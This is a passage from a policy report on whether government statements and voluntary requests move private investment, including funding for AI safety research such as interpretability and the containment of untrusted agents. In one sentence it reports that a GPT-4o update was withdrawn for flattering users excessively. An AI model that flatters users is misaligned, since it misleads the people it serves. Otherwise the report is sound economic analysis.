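The Commission opened bidding for the data centers, which it calls gigafactories, on July 30, 2026. Each should have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. The Commission hopes that €10 billion of public money will draw in €20 billion of private investment, according to McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, reported the same day that only about €1 billion was committed. The Commission had raised the number of planned sites from five to seven after strong interest in an earlier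 round, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. That interest is the best sign of a private response, but expressing interest requires little commitment. The companies were also responding to a possible subsidy, since the EU can pay up to 17% of the cost of building and equipping each site.

Estimates of how much private AI investment in Europe grew after the Paris summit conflict. Stanford HAI found that it grew by only 7.2% in 2025. According to figures Warso cites, venture capital in European AI companies rose by roughly 70%, from just over $10 billion in 2024 to about $17.5 billion in 2025. The estimates may differ partly because databases classify AI companies differently. When Warso and Keseru searched for AI companies founded in Europe since 2020, they found 8,036 in the Crunchbase database and 13,361 in its competitor, Dealroom.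 The private pledge works out at €30 billion a year, more than either estimate for Europe in 2025, but it may include companies' own spending on data centers and equipment, which neither estimate is designed to capture.

### Does strategy follow capital?

Warso goes further and concludes from the Paris announcement that private investors were shaping public strategy. European AI was already attracting more money because the market was maturing, American AI companies had become expensive, and Europe had plenty of talent. Warso asks whether the pledged capital "was coming anyway". If so, the pledge mattered mainly because it helped the Commission argue for deregulation.

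The investors' conditions support this reading. In their pledge letter, they asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Later in 2025 the Commission proposed to extend some of the act's deadlines and narrow its rules for high-risk systems. Warso cites the researcher Leevi Saari, who calls this an "inversion of conditionality" because private financiers were attaching conditions to their cooperation with the state. The timing suggests that the letter influenced the Commission but doesn't prove it, because the Commission was already under pressure to simplify the law. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness had described regulation as an obstacle.

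American companies have also played a growing part in AI policy. Technology leaders had pushed for a national strategy before the 2019 order. Between the Congress of 2017–18 and the current one, industry's share of witnesses at hearings on AI rose from 13% to 37%, while academia's fell from 26% to 15%. Stanford HAI suggests that companies now build most of the leading models and so have more technical knowledge to offer. Testifying shows that companies have access to lawmakers, but it is weaker evidence of influence than a change in policy would be.

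CSIS makes the main argument that influence also runs from government to investors. Federal agencies funded early AI programs in the 1950s, the first chatbot in the 1960s and medical diagnosis systems in the 1970s, and companies later built products on the results of public research. On this view, public research makes private research more productive rather than displacing it. This history is evidence that decades of public grants can create opportunities for private investors, but not that a strategy document can.

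Warso also accepts that moving money within EU programs shows that the Commission now considers AI ready for wide commercial use. A policy can affect investment even if investors asked for it. If the €150 billion really depended on simpler rules, European regulation was holding back a good deal of private money. But the investors may have planned to invest anyway and set the condition as a bargaining tactic. Comparing AI investment before and after any delay to the AI Act would help to show which explanation is right, though the worldwide boom will affect both periods.

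The EU will struggle to make such comparisons because it does not consistently track its own AI spending. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors recommended that the Commission label AI support in the same way across all its programs. The Commission refused, citing the cost and administrative burden.

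## Requests to companies backed by the possibility of regulation

The investors behind the Paris pledge offered Europe money and asked for lighter rules. A government can instead offer no money and ask companies to change what they do, while keeping open the option of regulating them. The government may never use that option.

A company may comply with a government request to avoid a rule, or to shape one it expects anyway. Alcoa, the aluminum producer, cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 22.5% below their 1990 level, then backed a mandatory climate law and wanted it to credit past cuts, according to the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*. Other companies comply mainly to improve their reputation with customers, neighbors or regulators.

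### When a threat works

Suppose a rule would cost a company 100, and doing what officials ask would cost 20. Agreeing to the request saves the company money on average if it lowers the chance of the rule by more than 20 percentage points.

| Situation | Chance of a rule if the company refuses | Chance if it complies | Expected saving | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials will probably act unless companies do | 50% | 20% | 30 | Yes |
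| Officials will act almost regardless | 95% | 90% | 5 | No |
| Officials have lost interest | 10% | 5% | 5 | No |
| Officials judge ten companies together, and only this one complies | 50% | 47% | 3 | No |

A threat of regulation works best when the rule is likely but still avoidable. If the rule looks inevitable, a company may start complying early to spread the cost, but it has little reason to do more than the rule will require. A threat can be easier to believe than a forecast about other investors because officials are talking about their own future actions. This advantage is greater for an agency that can already regulate than for a president who needs a vote in Congress.

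When officials judge an industry as a whole, each company would rather let the others make the concessions. American drug companies faced this problem in the early 1990s. Merck pledged in 1990 to keep its price increases at or below inflation, and at first no other major company followed. Health care reform then became a leading political issue, and by March 1993 nine companies had made the pledge. Their trade association asked the Justice Department for permission to enforce a common limit, but the department refused that October.

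*Coordinating on Lower Prices* (Ellison and Wolfram, 2006) found that the companies had coordinated anyway. Of the 162 list-price changes the study recorded in the six months to October 1993, 82 were increases of about 4.2%. Companies that sold more drugs for the elderly, and so had more to fear from Medicare price limits, were more likely to choose that figure. The prices buyers actually paid for antibiotics showed only faint signs of coordination, possibly because the companies cared most about the prices politicians could see.

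The clustering was weaker in every other half-year of the study, including those after the reform began to fail. The companies' research spending growth also slowed more than their sales growth. Ellison and Wolfram suggest that companies saw less reason to develop new drugs whose prices the government might limit. A threat of regulation can therefore change visible behavior while discouraging research.

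### The 33/50 program

The best-measured request of this kind came in 1991, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. EPA's *The 33/50 Program* gives the national goals as reductions of 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, measured from 1988. Companies chose their own targets and faced no penalty for staying out or dropping out. The agency offered technical help, certificates and a mention in its reports.

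Only 1,294 (13%) of the 10,167 companies the EPA invited joined, but they had produced 58.8% of the releases in 1990. The country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early.

The success looks less impressive given the other pressures on companies and the way the program counted cuts. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, was already phasing out two of the chemicals because they damage the ozone layer, and Congress had tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. The 1988 baseline also let companies count cuts they had made before the program existed. A company that released 100 tons in 1988 and 75 in 1990 had achieved about three-quarters of the first goal before the EPA wrote to it.

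Between 1990 and 1996, companies that joined the program cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 59.3%, and other companies cut theirs by 42.9%. The program's estimated effect is 16.4 percentage points in a simple difference-in-differences comparison, but economists disagree about whether the companies that joined would have cut more anyway.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry and adjusted for differences between companies that joined the program and those that did not. Joining led to a statistically significant fall in releases from 1991 to 1993. Later researchers put the fall at less than 19%. Joining also lowered companies' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profitability. The lower return suggests that companies acted on their pledges. Khanna and Damon attributed joining to public recognition and the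 hope of avoiding legal liability and the costs of mandatory rules.

Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, found little evidence that companies that joined the program had cut pollution more than other companies. The effect disappeared once they allowed for the general downward trend. They concluded that the program had seemed to work mainly because it gave companies credit for earlier reductions.

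Vidovic and Khanna's second study, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (2011), compared individual plants, because a company counted as a participant even if only one of its plants joined. Among 2,034 plants owned by 197 participating companies, it compared those that had made their own commitment with those that had not. Releases fell, but committing made no difference. This test could miss a real effect, because a company that had pledged to cut its total releases may have made the cuts at plants that had made no commitment.

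### The reward for joining

*Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) reached the opposite conclusion and offered an explanation based on inspectors. The study followed 319 manufacturers with 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995. Companies that had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 were about 12 percentage points more likely to join, compared with an average rate of about 50%. Companies also joined more often in states with more members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, where stricter rules were more likely. Selling directly to consumers made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that companies joined to attract environmentally minded shoppers.

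The EPA had promised that joiners would "receive no relief from normal enforcement attention". Innes and Sam estimated that joining nonetheless reduced inspections of a company's plants by 37% by 1995 and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44%. If they are right, the EPA got the pollution cuts in exchange for leniency. Leniency requires no extra spending, but it harms the public if the skipped inspections would have caught violations.

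Inspections might also have fallen without any bargain, because companies with unusually bad records in 1989 and 1990 were likely to have more ordinary ones later. Innes and Sam tested whether the kind of company that joined could explain the drop and found no sign that it did, but their evidence cannot show that anyone at the agency meant to reward joiners.

Innes and Sam estimate that joining the program cut companies' releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level, a very large effect, and that 70% to 85% of it came in the first year. All joiners together cut releases by 59.3% by 1996, so the estimate implies that without the program they would have cut them by only about 14%, while other companies cut theirs by 42.9%. This comparison is rough because the samples differ. Innes and Sam did find that companies with smaller earlier reductions were more likely to join, which fits such a gap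 but conflicts with the explanation that joiners were seeking credit for old cuts.

Other researchers have not settled the matter. *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) also found that companies inspected before the program were more likely to join and then to cut their releases. A review of voluntary programs in the United States, Europe and Japan in *Resources* magazine (2007) put their effects between zero and 28%. The effect of 33/50 was well above the others, and those of energy programs were nearer 5%. Stronger incentives mostly attracted more participants and did little to increase each one's cuts. The 33/50 program probably reduced releases, but by much less than the total fall suggests.

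### Companies that respond without joining

If the threat of regulation leads companies to cut pollution whether or not they join a voluntary program, comparing joiners with non-joiners will miss its effect. The metal-finishing industry, which plates and coats metal parts, is an example. The EPA proposed limits on its wastewater in 1995, then launched a voluntary program with the industry before proposing stricter limits in 2001. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, studied 199 plants, of which 65 joined. Between 1995 and 2003, average air emissions fell by 7% at the joiners and 56% at the others, though the others had started with almost three times as much pollution. After adjusting for such differences, Brouhle and colleagues found that joining led to little or no additional reduction over the whole period. The threatened rule was associated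 with large cuts in both groups.

Their measure of the threat is the change in the share of a plant's emissions that the rule would have covered. One weakness is that a plant that cuts those chemicals for any reason lowers both this share and its total emissions, so the two will tend to move together even if nobody feared the rule. In 2003 the EPA exempted the industry after calculating that the rule would close half of its small contract shops.

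In a second case, Ohio invited its 100 largest polluters to join a voluntary program in 2007, and 44 accepted. Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, found that emissions fell significantly among the invited plants whether or not they joined. The plants may have cut emissions because they saw being on the state's list as a threat. But the largest polluters also had the most to cut, and some were probably on the list because of a year of unusually high emissions.

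Companies tend to keep few of the improvements they make under pressure once that pressure ends. Griffiths and colleagues cite research on Climate Wise, a federal energy program whose gains disappeared within one or two years. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* tracked about 12,000 plants until 2013, 18 years after 33/50 closed. During the program, participating plants adopted more practices that prevent pollution at its source, and more that treat or recycle waste, than other plants did. Afterward, they kept only their lead in treatment and recycling. Self-regulation by industry groups is also hard to maintain without explicit penalties, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program.

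### What AI companies promised

The White House used the same approach with AI companies. In July 2023 it obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect, so both sides understood that rules might follow. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

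The companies promised to prioritize research on the risks AI poses to society, including by "advancing AI safety research". They named no budget, number of staff or deadline.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, twenty companies made more specific promises about risk. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they agreed to assess their models, define an intolerable level of risk, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. They also promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would do this. The companies repeated the pledge to research societal risks and agreed to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risk, again without specifying an amount.

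Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the White House text into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence on each of the 16 companies up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

| What the company did | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
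|---|---|
| Reported what its models can do | 16 |
| Joined a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Shared safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Shared non-public safety information with the government | 2 |
| Tested its models for all the risks the White House named | 2 |
| Gave its trust and safety team resources or authority | 2 |
| Had a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Helped the public understand AI's abilities and limits | 0 |

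Companies scored highest on items that cost little or help sell products. Wang and colleagues note that companies already have a commercial incentive to describe what their models can do. Protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, had the lowest average score, at 17%. Some companies may protect their weights well without saying so, since publishing the details could help a thief.

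The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments. This is the selection problem again, because the White House started with companies that were already doing much of what it wanted. The later group also included companies such as Palantir that are not mainly model developers, so some of the promises hardly applied to them.

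### Publishing a policy and moving resources

Safety research was only one of the 30 questions, and Wang and colleagues gave the point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, so a company with hundreds of safety researchers scores the same on that question as one with a small team and a few papers. The study can show that a company does some safety research, but not that the White House caused it to do more.

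OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research even though it reportedly did not give one of its safety teams the computing power it had promised. On July 5, 2023, about two weeks before the White House announcement, OpenAI created a team to study how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured up to then. *Fortune* reported that the team never received that share, and Jan Leike, who had helped to lead it, wrote on resigning that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit.

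OpenAI made its most concrete promise before the official commitments and abandoned the team when governments' interest in AI safety was near its height. Neither decision looks like a response to a government request, although the company knew in July 2023 that regulation was under discussion.

The Seoul promises produced more documents, with twelve of the twenty signatories publishing a framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and the scores were low. The frameworks were often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its commitments. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since their standards came from industries with decades of practice, such as aviation and nuclear power.

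*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that Anthropic and G42, an Emirati AI company, promised to commission outside reviews of whether they follow their own frameworks. Such a review could show that a company ran the tests it promised to run. To find out whether a government request led a company to move resources, researchers would also need figures for its safety staff, computing power and budget from before and after the request. There appears to be no consistent public record of these figures.

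### After the official tone changed

The American government's attitude changed abruptly in 2025. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, his first day in office. Wang and colleagues note that nobody withdrew the companies' voluntary commitments, but a federal rule to back them had become less likely. In February, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month, and the American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June. The British government also kept postponing a planned law on the most powerful models.

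Companies kept publishing safety policies in 2025, which suggests that they had not been doing so only to please Washington and London. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a first framework from Amazon and a strengthened one from Google DeepMind, both dated 2025. But there were also signs that companies were becoming less strict. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025, several weeks before it published a safety report on it. In April, OpenAI said it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which suggests that it was watching rivals at least as closely as officials.

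Companies also had legal reasons to continue publishing. The EU's obligations for developers of general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and in September California passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues point out that new legislation increasingly builds on the frameworks companies first wrote voluntarily. A company that sells its models worldwide has to follow EU and California law even if the US federal government has lost interest. Because the threat of regulation had partly moved from the federal government to the EU and California, the continued publishing is not good evidence that companies would act without such a threat.

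Official interest revived in 2026. Trump introduced a voluntary system for early government access to new models in June, and Burnham called for human control of AI on November 30. The British statement is only days old. The American system covers access and testing rather than research, so even full participation would not show that companies had moved researchers to safety.

### Other pressures on companies

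Companies have several other reasons to do safety work, and the effects of some are easier to trace than those of official requests. Business customers want models that follow instructions and do not invent facts, so some reliability research pays for itself, and companies would do it whatever governments said.

Incidents can change company practice within days, and lawsuits can do so almost as quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively, then said it would test for this behavior before future releases. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the company introduced parental controls the next month. Both changes closely matched the complaints, which makes their cause easier to identify than when a change follows a broad official request. However,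 one change was a test and the other a product feature, and neither needed a larger research program.

Staff may have more influence over research itself. Leike joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, and a company that neglects safety could lose researchers to a competitor that offers them more computing power.

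## Could signaling alone move private money into AI safety research?

Private money for AI safety research comes from AI companies, philanthropies and venture investors. They want different things from the research, so a government statement that moves one group may have no effect on the others.

### Who pays now

AI companies probably spend the most on AI safety research, but they publish no comparable figures. Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. If each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing power, the total would be a few hundred million dollars. That cost per person is a guess, and large experiments could make it several times higher.

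Counting publications does not help much in measuring how much research companies devote to safety. *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, a January 2026 post, estimates this share from the volume of safety papers but calls the connection dubious. Companies benefit from publishing safety findings and from keeping secret the research that improves their models, so safety's share of papers probably overstates its share of research effort.

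Philanthropies announce more of their spending. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest, estimates giving by donor, and *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a study of how the field's research directions arose, gives a figure for venture capital. Some funds are joint. AI developers and philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, and Britain's Alignment Project combines public and private money.

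| Who pays | Amount | What the amount counts |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy, 2025 | Over $60 million | Money it directed to grants |
| Longview Philanthropy, 2026 | About $354 million | Twice the rise in its website's running total between the end of 2025 and June |
| Macroscopic Ventures, 2026 | $100 million | A plan mentioned in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 | $20 million to $40 million | A plan the fund announced |
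| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million (about $36 million) | Government, company and philanthropic money together |
| AI Safety Fund, since late 2023 | Over $10 million | Money from AI developers and philanthropies |
| Venture investors | About $268 million | Shares bought in safety start-ups, as a total and not per year |

Adding these amounts would count some money twice, because philanthropies contribute to the joint funds. The 2026 estimate for Longview could also be far off if a few large grants fell in the first half of the year. The largest gap is in the figures for Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy formerly called Open Philanthropy. The bulletin counts only the public grants of two of Coefficient's funds, and its author does not know how much Coefficient gave privately.

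Giving was growing quickly before the American government named any safety research a priority in 2025. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the world spent $10 million to $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. In the table, the 2026 figures for just three philanthropies total roughly $480 million. Such estimates use different definitions, and the overview counts only research on risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction, so it leaves out most work on everyday reliability. But Longview's giving more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, so a rise after 2025 need not be due to any government statement.

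Researchers' attention does not follow grants closely either. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found that interpretability gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict, while funding for AI governance outpaced publications. Many interpretability researchers work at companies or universities that pay their salaries, which may explain part of the gap. The study also found that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, though large philanthropic plans for 2026 may have reversed that.

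### From the Action Plan to AI Forge

The closest thing to a test of signaling in AI safety began with the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan states that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It names three kinds of research as the remedy: interpretability, which makes the behavior of AI systems understandable to people; control, which makes the systems reliably do what people intend; and adversarial robustness, which keeps them working under deliberate attack.

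The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that DARPA (the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research) lead a development program, that the next national research plan include the three topics, and that academics probe AI systems for weaknesses at a hackathon. AGORA's archived copy of the plan gives no funding amount for any of these recommendations.

Outside experts welcomed the idea but worried about how it would be carried out. Joe O'Brien of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, hoped the program would take on topics that industry neglects, such as interactions among many AI agents. Jenny Marron, also of IAPS, noted that the three executive orders issued with the plan addressed only accelerating AI, and that agencies would have to make tradeoffs after budget and staff cuts.

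In January 2026, DARPA brought eight leading AI companies together with the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies to agree on research problems. On June 1, DARPA and the National Science Foundation launched the AI Forge program and published 15 challenges, five for each of the three topics. The challenges range from tracing why an agent failed after hundreds of steps to building sandboxes that contain agents that are not fully trusted.

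In *AI Forge*, DARPA officials wrote that the government had to act because private industry does not focus on problems that "lack immediate commercial payoff". They hoped to reduce the risk of the research enough to "create viable pathways for frontier AI companies to invest". NSF gave the same reason for government action in its announcement.

AI Forge offers modest funding. In *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information to universities, DARPA expected to make several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year. By August 2026 the forum's website gave a lower figure for the first round, a cap of $1.5 million per project including overhead but not computing costs (GovSignals, *About AI Forge*). Ten awards at that cap would total $15 million, about half of what the nonprofit research group FAR.AI raised from several funders (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30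 Million in Multi-Funder Support*).

Universities responded quickly, sending DARPA nearly 130 replies in three weeks. The website listed 129 participating institutions in August, before any project had started. But replying committed a university to very little, and the request came with the prospect of grants, so the replies are not evidence about private money.

For about ten months, between July 2025 and June 2026, the government's program consisted of a recommendation and a workshop. That is close to pure signaling, but its effect is hard to isolate for two reasons. DARPA has its own large research budget, so companies and universities had reason to expect money from the start. The companies also helped choose the 15 challenges and presumably favored problems they already cared about, so if they now spend more on agent sandboxes, they may have planned to do so anyway. Nobody appears to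 have published figures for private spending on the three topics before and after the plan.

On the program page for *AI Forge*, DARPA offers companies credibility in national security, alignment with official policy, access to university talent and a say in how the government will verify AI systems. It does not rely on the importance of the research to persuade them. A company that wants to sell to the Defense Department can benefit from all four. The say in verification may be the most valuable, because a supplier that helps write the tests is more likely to pass them.

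The report shows other investors that large buyers want safer systems, much as the Air Force's open topics showed that a customer was interested. But it also includes the government's judgment that the returns are not yet high enough. Like a central bank that promises low rates because it expects a weak economy, DARPA asks for investment and explains in the same document why investors have stayed away.

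DARPA also wants universities to share their work under permissive open-source licenses. Open licenses make the results cheaper for companies to build on, but they also give each company a reason to wait for the results instead of paying for similar work.

### Britain put money down first

Britain took a different route a week after the American plan, launching the Alignment Project through its AI Security Institute on July 30, 2025, with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in Amazon Web Services computing credits, and introductions to private investors for projects with commercial potential. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the American plan had just called for similar funding.

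The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and Canadian and British public bodies. OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and several private funds joined later. They helped raise the total from £15 million to £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, nearly half of the increase.

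This is the clearest case of private money joining a government's AI safety effort, and it followed public money, not a statement. The government also did work that a donor would otherwise have to do, such as finding reviewers and choosing among proposals. It is unclear how much of the private money was additional. OpenAI might have given the £5.6 million to safety researchers anyway, and the sum is about a thousandth of one percent of what the company expects to spend on computing up to 2030.

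The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, far more than it could support. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each. Funding the whole shortlist at that average would have cost about £45 million. Many of the proposals may have been weak, but in 2025 the field was probably short of grants rather than applicants. A statement that alignment matters would have added more applicants.

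One of the 60 grants went to a team that includes Stephen Morris, who with Hyun Song Shin modeled how public information can mislead investors. The team will study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. A grant may have been needed to attract an economist of his standing to the subject, or it may only have coincided with his interest.

### The case for signaling

The argument that words alone could work rests on several premises, and they are not equally strong.

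The case for signaling starts from the amount of private AI investment. A tenth of one percent of the American total in 2025 would be about $286 million, roughly eight times the Alignment Project's first round. This premise is sound, but it shows only that a private response would be valuable, not that signaling would produce one.

The argument also depends on investors holding back because they think safety research could be profitable but are unsure that others will join in or that customers will care. This is plausible for some kinds of work, such as safety testing. A test is worth more when many buyers accept its results, so a testing company may wait for customers while customers wait for an accepted test. It is much less plausible for a mathematical theory of how future systems might go wrong.

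Next, the statement has to reduce that doubt, which requires a speaker who knows or controls something that investors do not. The Defense Department can say with authority what it intends to buy. Officials can tell an AI company or a specialist donor less about which research is promising, because those funders employ people who work on it full time. DARPA drew on the companies' knowledge when it wrote its list, so the list could have told them little that was new.

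Finally, the rest of the statement must not cancel the encouragement. The Action Plan does not meet this condition. It named interpretability as a priority, but its first recommendations are to remove regulations that slow AI down, which made it less likely that any company would have to do interpretability research.

### Who captures the benefit

The main objection is that private funders hold back because safety research is unprofitable for them, and that doubt has little to do with it. Suppose, using the figures from this report's earlier investment example, that a company pays 10 for a project that might stop AI agents from deceiving their users. Success would be worth 30 to society. But competitors can read the paper and copy the method, and the public benefits from fewer failures whoever paid for the work. If the company captures 20% of the value, it receives 6, which is less than it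 spent.

The company then loses 4 even if it is certain that the project will succeed, so a government statement cannot make the project profitable just by raising the company's confidence.

A project's appropriability is the share of its value that the funder captures. The table shows how appropriability changes the chance of success a funder needs before paying, with no grant and with a government grant of 5.

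| Share captured | Received if the project succeeds | Chance of success needed without a grant | Chance needed with a grant of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |
| 20% | 6 | No chance is high enough | 83% |
| 40% | 12 | 83% | 42% |
| 60% | 18 | 56% | 28% |
| 100% | 30 | 33% | 17% |

If the company's share is 20%, the grant of 5 makes the project worthwhile for the company only if success is more than 83% likely, and few research projects are that likely to succeed. If the chance is 50%, the company expects to receive 3, so it needs a grant of at least 7. The government would then pay more than two dollars for every private dollar. Few safety projects would meet the standard set by Kratsios and Vought, who want at least three private dollars for each federal dollar in prizes.

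A legal duty works differently because it penalizes companies that skip the work. A company that expects to receive 3 from a project costing 10 will still carry it out if skipping it would cost more than 7 in fines or lost sales. The duty applies regardless of how much of the benefit the company captures, and it binds competitors too. But officials can require only what they can describe and check, such as a set of tests before release, so they can't order a breakthrough in interpretability.

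The table makes safety research look more attractive than it is, because it assumes the company would otherwise do nothing. The same researchers and computing power could instead improve the company's next model. If that work would earn a profit of 5, a company that captures 40% of the value of a safety project would turn the project down even if success were guaranteed, since the project's profit would be only 2.

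### Safety work that sells

The objection depends on a low share, but for some safety work the share is high. Customers do not want an agent that deletes their files or leaks their data, so companies that sell agents have a commercial reason to work on containing and correcting them. Several of DARPA's challenges involve work of this kind, despite the report's general claim about commercial payoff. The $268 million that venture investors have put into safety start-ups is further evidence, because these investors expect a return.

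Some benefits also come from greater trust in AI as a whole. The British government argued at the Alignment Project's launch that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption. A company with 40% of the market would get about 40% of any growth that came from that trust, even if it gave its methods away. Its gain in the example would be 12, so it might pay for the research if it were confident enough, and a government statement could tip its decision. Smaller companies would wait for it to act.

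But signaling adds nothing to a project that is already profitable. It can matter only where a company would capture enough of the value to be interested but is not yet confident enough to invest. Existing sales of safety work therefore show that companies will fund some of it, but they only partly support the claim that government statements alone would lead companies to fund more.

### Donors and their reasons

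Philanthropies do not need to capture any of the value of the research they fund. A donor who cares about the public counts the full 30, so a statement could change the donor's decision just as it changed the chip company's. In principle, donors are the private funders most open to signaling about safety research.

The largest donors have been in the field longer than most governments, so they learn little from a ministry's opinion. Newer donors without specialist staff may give it more weight. An official endorsement also makes it easier to persuade a foundation's board that a cause is respectable, though nobody seems to have measured that effect in AI safety.

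A priority statement could even reduce giving. Many donors to AI safety belong to the effective altruism movement, which looks for causes that others neglect. If they believe that a government is about to fund interpretability, they may move their money to something else. This is sensible when the statement comes with a budget, but otherwise the field loses those donors without gaining government money.

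### Expecting a rule

Companies might also act on a statement because they read it as a sign that rules are coming, as some may have done when they signed voluntary commitments at the White House. Suppose a company would lose $7 million by starting a safety project now, while catching up in a hurry after a rule took effect would cost it $20 million. The company should start now if it thinks the chance of a rule is above 35%. A statement that raised its estimate from 30% to 40% would be enough to change its decision.

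This is the only way words alone could persuade a company to fund research whose benefits it can't fully capture, because it raises the cost of doing nothing. The American plan is poorly suited to this. It favors fewer rules, and its only hint of stricter oversight is a line that regulators should over time explore using evaluations in applying existing law. That gives companies some reason to invest in testing their models, but almost no reason to expect that they will be required to understand them.

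### Which research would respond

Nobody has measured how private funding for AI safety responds to government priority statements, so the ranking below is a judgment based on these arguments and on evidence from other industries. It concerns the extra money a statement might bring, which can be small even where private spending is already large.

| Kind of research | Who gains privately | Likely response to words alone |
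|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and assurance, such as shared tests and audit records | Testing companies, and developers that sell to cautious buyers | The largest, because a test becomes more valuable as more buyers accept it |
| Containing and monitoring AI agents | Companies that sell agents | Moderate, mainly where a government buyer describes what it needs |
| Security against attacks | Developers and security companies | Small, because customers already pay for much of it |
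| Interpretability | Developers that use it to find faults | Small from companies, somewhat larger from new donors |
| Theory and methods for systems more capable than today's | Hardly anyone for years | Close to none from companies, some from donors |

Signaling alone is most likely to draw private money into AI evaluation, because an official statement can solve the coordination problem there. DARPA's report calls for common measures of robustness that officials could rely on when they certify a system. The Action Plan tells government bodies to publish guidelines for testing AI and to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to share methods. Those steps cost little, and a start-up can learn from them which tests its customers are likely to ask for.

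Many safety researchers consider the research at the bottom of the table the most important, because it concerns systems that people may be unable to supervise. Priority statements alone are least likely to attract private money to it. For example, the Alignment Project could support the Canadian nonprofit LawZero in designing an AI system that checks hypotheses and has as little tendency to act on its own as possible. That system has no customers waiting to buy it, so a government that wants it has to fund it or find a donor who will.

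### How a response could mislead

Some of the apparent response would be relabeling of existing work. When DARPA asked universities what they could contribute to AI Forge, the University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* asked staff whose work already fitted the three topics to come forward, so that the university could include their expertise and past results in its reply. That is a sensible way to answer the request, but if 129 universities did the same, the country would appear to have much more interpretability research without anyone having started a new experiment.

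The same caution applies to companies. In October 2026, 15 months after the Action Plan, Mace AI (2026) announced that it would fund a doctoral student in a laboratory that studies interpretability and safety at the University of Virginia, one of the 129 institutions in AI Forge. The fellowship covers one academic year and can be renewed. Mace AI's stated reason was that university researchers develop methods that outsiders can inspect and verify. The fellowship's timing and the university's membership in AI Forge are not enough to count it as a response to the plan.

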